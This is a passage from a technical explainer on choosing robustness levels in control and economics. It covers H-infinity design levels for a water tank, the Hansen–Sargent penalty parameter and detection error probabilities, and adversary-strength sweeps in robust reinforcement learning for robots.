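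That choice is slightly too cautious, because the game's controller usually has a norm below the level used in the design. The controller designed for γ = 2 has a norm of 1.65 and also meets the requirement, but only just. With this controller, the deviation in the faulty tank shrinks by 0.5 percent per step. No linear controller for this tank can tolerate every error with a gain of 0.71, because 1/γ* is 0.707.

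The theorem covers every stable error of a given size, including delays, so it can be far too conservative for one particular error. If only the pump is uncertain, K = 1 keeps the tank stable until the pump delivers twice its setting, and LQR does so until the pump delivers 3.2 times its setting. LQR therefore tolerates more pump error, despite its higher norm. In that case the designer should consider only the gain from w to u, which is 1 for both controllers.

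The designer has to measure the size of the error by experiment. On dry days, the designer can compare each new water level with the model's prediction. If the prediction errors have an energy of 9 and the output has an energy of 100, the error gain is at least 0.3. The test may have missed the worst pattern, in which case the gain is higher, so it is sensible to add a margin.

### The penalty parameter in economics

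Economists can rarely run such experiments. Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent, who brought robust control into economics, study decision makers who have one model of the economy and fear that it is slightly wrong. In *Robustness and Uncertainty Aversion* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2002), an opponent may replace the model with another but incurs a penalty of θ for each unit of relative entropy (Kullback–Leibler divergence) between them. A large θ means a weak opponent. As with the energy budget, θ is also the Lagrange multiplier for a fixed cap on relative entropy.

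If the shocks are normal with variance one and the opponent shifts their mean by w, the relative entropy is w²/2. The penalty is therefore (θ/2)w², so θ/2 corresponds to γ². Up to constant factors, this θ is the reciprocal of the risk parameter in risk-sensitive control, which is also written θ.

If θ is too low, the opponent can drive the decision maker's objective to minus infinity whatever plan the decision maker chooses. Economists call the lowest workable value of θ the breakdown point. For the tank without discounting, the breakdown point is θ = 4, because γ*² is 2.

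QuantEcon's *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing*, an online lecture, finds the breakdown point for a household deciding how much to save. The solution contains a square root that is no longer real when the penalty on the opponent's shifts is too low. With the lecture's discount factor of 0.9971 and a variance of 0.01 for news about the household's marginal utility, the penalty must be at least about 4,750 per squared unit of shift. This number is hard to interpret because it depends on the units of utility.

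We also cannot use data on saving to infer how much robustness real households want. The lecture shows that a household saves more if it fears model error more and less if it has a lower discount factor, and that the two effects can cancel exactly. Many combinations of fear and discount factor therefore predict the same saving.

### Alternatives that the data cannot rule out

Barillas, Hansen and Sargent (2009), in *Doubts or Variability?*, chose θ with a statistical test instead. For each θ, they imagine a statistician who has to decide whether the baseline model or the opponent's worst-case model generated the available data. The detection error probability is

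p = ½(p_A + p_B)

where p_A is the chance of a wrong choice if the baseline is true, and p_B is the chance if the worst-case model is true. At p = 0.5 the statistician might as well toss a coin. At p close to zero the data almost always expose the worst-case model, so there is little reason to prepare for it.

QuantEcon's *Doubts or Variability?* works through the calculation for 235 quarters of US consumption after the war. In the baseline, consumption grows by 0.495 percent per quarter on average, with normal shocks that have a standard deviation of 0.5 percent. The opponent lowers the mean of each standardized shock by |w|. The sum of T such shocks then has a mean of 0 in one model and −|w|T in the other, with a standard deviation of √T in both. The best test picks the model whose mean is closer. It errs when the sum strays more than |w|T/2 from the true mean in the wrong direction, which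 gives

p = Φ(−|w|√T/2)

where Φ(c) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below c. Since Φ(−1.28) is 0.10, setting p = 0.10 gives

|w| = 2 × 1.28/√235 ≈ 0.167

The worst-case model lowers average growth from 0.495 to 0.411 percent per quarter. This change is hard to detect, but it leaves consumption about 18 percent lower after 60 years. In this economy, |w| equals the standard deviation of the shocks divided by the product of (1 − discount factor) and the penalty parameter θ. With a discount factor of 0.995, θ ≈ 5.98.

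The consumer's value is linear in log consumption, so every positive θ gives a finite answer, and the breakdown point would not have helped in choosing a value of θ.

Comparing values of θ across models can also mislead. In a second model of the same data, where the effects of shocks fade over time, a detection error probability of p = 0.10 corresponds to θ ≈ 1.20. The opponent is no stronger statistically, since |w| is still 0.167. Barillas and colleagues found that equal detection error probabilities gave nearly the same asset prices in both models.

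Someone still has to choose p, and the choice affects |w|, which rises to 0.215 at p = 0.05. But a probability of error is easier to discuss than a penalty in units of utility. The method could also guide adversarial training, at least for linear systems. *Provably Efficient Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive and Robust Adversarial RL* relies on the equivalence of risk-sensitive and robust adversarial RL in the linear-quadratic case, so the same calculation could set an adversary's penalty weight.

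When a disturbance fixed in advance is added to independent normal noise, only its total energy affects how easy it is to detect. For p = 0.10, the energy budget is 6.57 times the noise variance, however long the record is, so a longer record allows less disturbance per step.

### What a lower level costs under ordinary noise

If a system starts at rest and the only disturbance is an adversary with an energy budget, the resulting controller is the one at γ*. This changes when random noise is added. Lee and colleagues combine such noise with an adversary whose average squared push per step is at most ε, and they use bisection to find the γ at which the adversary would choose to use exactly ε. The more noise there is relative to ε, the closer the controller is to LQR.

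Suppose the noise in the tank has variance one. With p = 0.10, a record of 100 steps leaves room for ε = 0.066, which corresponds to γ ≈ 3.0. A record of 25 steps gives ε = 0.26 and γ ≈ 2.3. (The conversion is rough, because Lee and colleagues' adversary reacts to the noise and so differs from a fixed signal.)

Both levels are well above the 1.67 from the small gain example. The faulty tank in that example hardly recovers from a deviation, so the designer would detect the fault from 100 steps of data and correct the model. But the designer cannot use old data to detect that a pump will wear out next year. Detection error probabilities suit a system that stays the same but that the designer doesn't know exactly. If the system may change, the designer needs to estimate how much it may change.

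Either way, robustness has a price in ordinary performance. For a linear controller with gain K, Lee and colleagues start from an exact formula for the extra average cost:

Tr[Σ(K − K₀)ᵀ(R + BᵀPB)(K − K₀)]

Here K₀ is the LQR gain, P is the solution of the LQR Riccati equation, Σ is the long-run covariance of the state under K, and Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The tank gives these values:

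| Design level γ | Gain K | H-infinity norm | Error gain it tolerates | Extra average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ (LQR) | 0.618 | 1.90 | 0.53 | none |
| 5 | 0.637 | 1.86 | 0.54 | 0.06% |
| 3 | 0.673 | 1.79 | 0.56 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 0.758 | 1.65 | 0.60 | 3.4% |
| 1.67 | 0.846 | 1.55 | 0.65 | 8.6% |
| 1.41 (γ*) | 1.000 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 23.6% |

Raising the tolerated error from 0.53 to 0.60 carries a penalty of 3.4 percent. The next two increases are smaller but add more to the penalty, 5 percentage points to reach 0.65 and another 15 to reach 0.71.

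Lee and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on this extra cost for systems of any dimension. When γ is large, both bounds are proportional to the noise variance divided by γ⁴. In the tank, doubling γ from 5 to 10 does cut the extra cost by a factor of about 17.

The upper bound grows as the system becomes less controllable, meaning that the control has little effect on the state in some direction. The lower bound grows with the ability of disturbances to move the state under LQR. Lee and colleagues illustrate the first effect with a system of two states:

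x₁⁺ = x₁ + ρx₂ + w₁
x₂⁺ = x₂ + u + w₂

The control changes x₂ directly but affects x₁ only through ρ. As ρ rose from 0.3 to 1.2, the difference in cost between LQR and the robust controller for ε = 0.1 shrank steadily. Lowering γ therefore raises the cost most in systems that are hard to control. The adversary also does more damage in those systems, so a large increase in cost is not by itself a reason to accept less robustness.

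On a linear model of a Boeing 747, the robust controller for ε = 0.5 performed about as well as LQR under pure noise. When the mean of the noise drifted slowly, it did better than both LQR and an H-infinity controller, and better than a design that combined their aims. For a particular system, a table like the one above is more useful than the bounds, whose constants are too loose to give a number for γ.

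### Sweeping the strength in reinforcement learning

No such table exists for a neural network that controls a walking robot. Researchers instead train agents against adversaries of several strengths and compare them. Training reward is a poor basis for the comparison because, as Vinitsky and colleagues point out, a high reward may only mean that the adversary was weak, and a low reward may mean that the agent was weak. They therefore choose their training settings by testing agents, with no adversary present, on robots with altered mass and friction.

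In the humanoid study *Keep on Going* (AAAI 2026), an intermediate penalty λ per attack gave the best performance. With the same λ, the adversary attacked more often in harder tasks, so its activity adapted to the robot's difficulties, which a fixed number of attacks per episode would not allow.

On the real robot, agents trained this way crossed gravel in 93 percent of trials, sand in 90 percent and grass in 95 percent, compared with 71, 73 and 82 percent for agents trained with domain randomization. In a 120-second dance, the domain-randomized agent lost its balance after 65 seconds, while the other agent finished with 32 percent less tracking error. These trials support the method more than the choice of λ, because they did not compare agents trained at different values.

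One objection to sweeps is that they use the test conditions to choose the strength. Tessler and colleagues never trained their agents on the altered body masses, but they chose α using the results on those masses. The best strength can also depend on how strong the test attacks are. In Nie and colleagues' sweep, the best training caps were equal to the size of the test attacks or slightly above it, so a different cap would probably have been best against stronger attacks.

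Vinitsky and colleagues answer part of the objection by choosing settings on one set of altered robots, training ten new agents, and reporting results on both that set and eight further alterations. The two sets are not fully separate, because the second applies the highest and lowest friction values from the first to individual body parts. A stricter check would be to choose the adversary's strength using robots with altered masses and then test the agents with pushes.

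If the likely range of masses and friction is known, the agent can also train directly on that range (domain randomization). This can help, but training for the average over the range doesn't always produce a robust agent. On the first set of Hopper tests, domain randomization scored 2,662, against 2,039 for training with three adversaries. On HalfCheetah it scored only 3,864, against 5,659 with no robust training and 6,323 with five adversaries. The agent trained with domain randomization had learned to do well at low friction but did badly elsewhere, which can still give a good average during training.

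The range of values tested is an estimate of model error. An experimenter who scales a robot's mass from 0.7 to 1.3 times its normal value has assumed an error of up to 30 percent, much as a control designer assumes a gain for the model error. Measurements on the real robot can support that assumption, but a sweep in simulation cannot.

A sweep can also pick a strength by chance. Suppose five strengths are equally good and each measured score has a standard error of 100 points. On average, the highest of the five scores will be about 116 points too high. Training new agents at the chosen strength, as Vinitsky and colleagues did with their chosen settings, removes this bias from the reported score, but the chosen strength is still no better than the other four.
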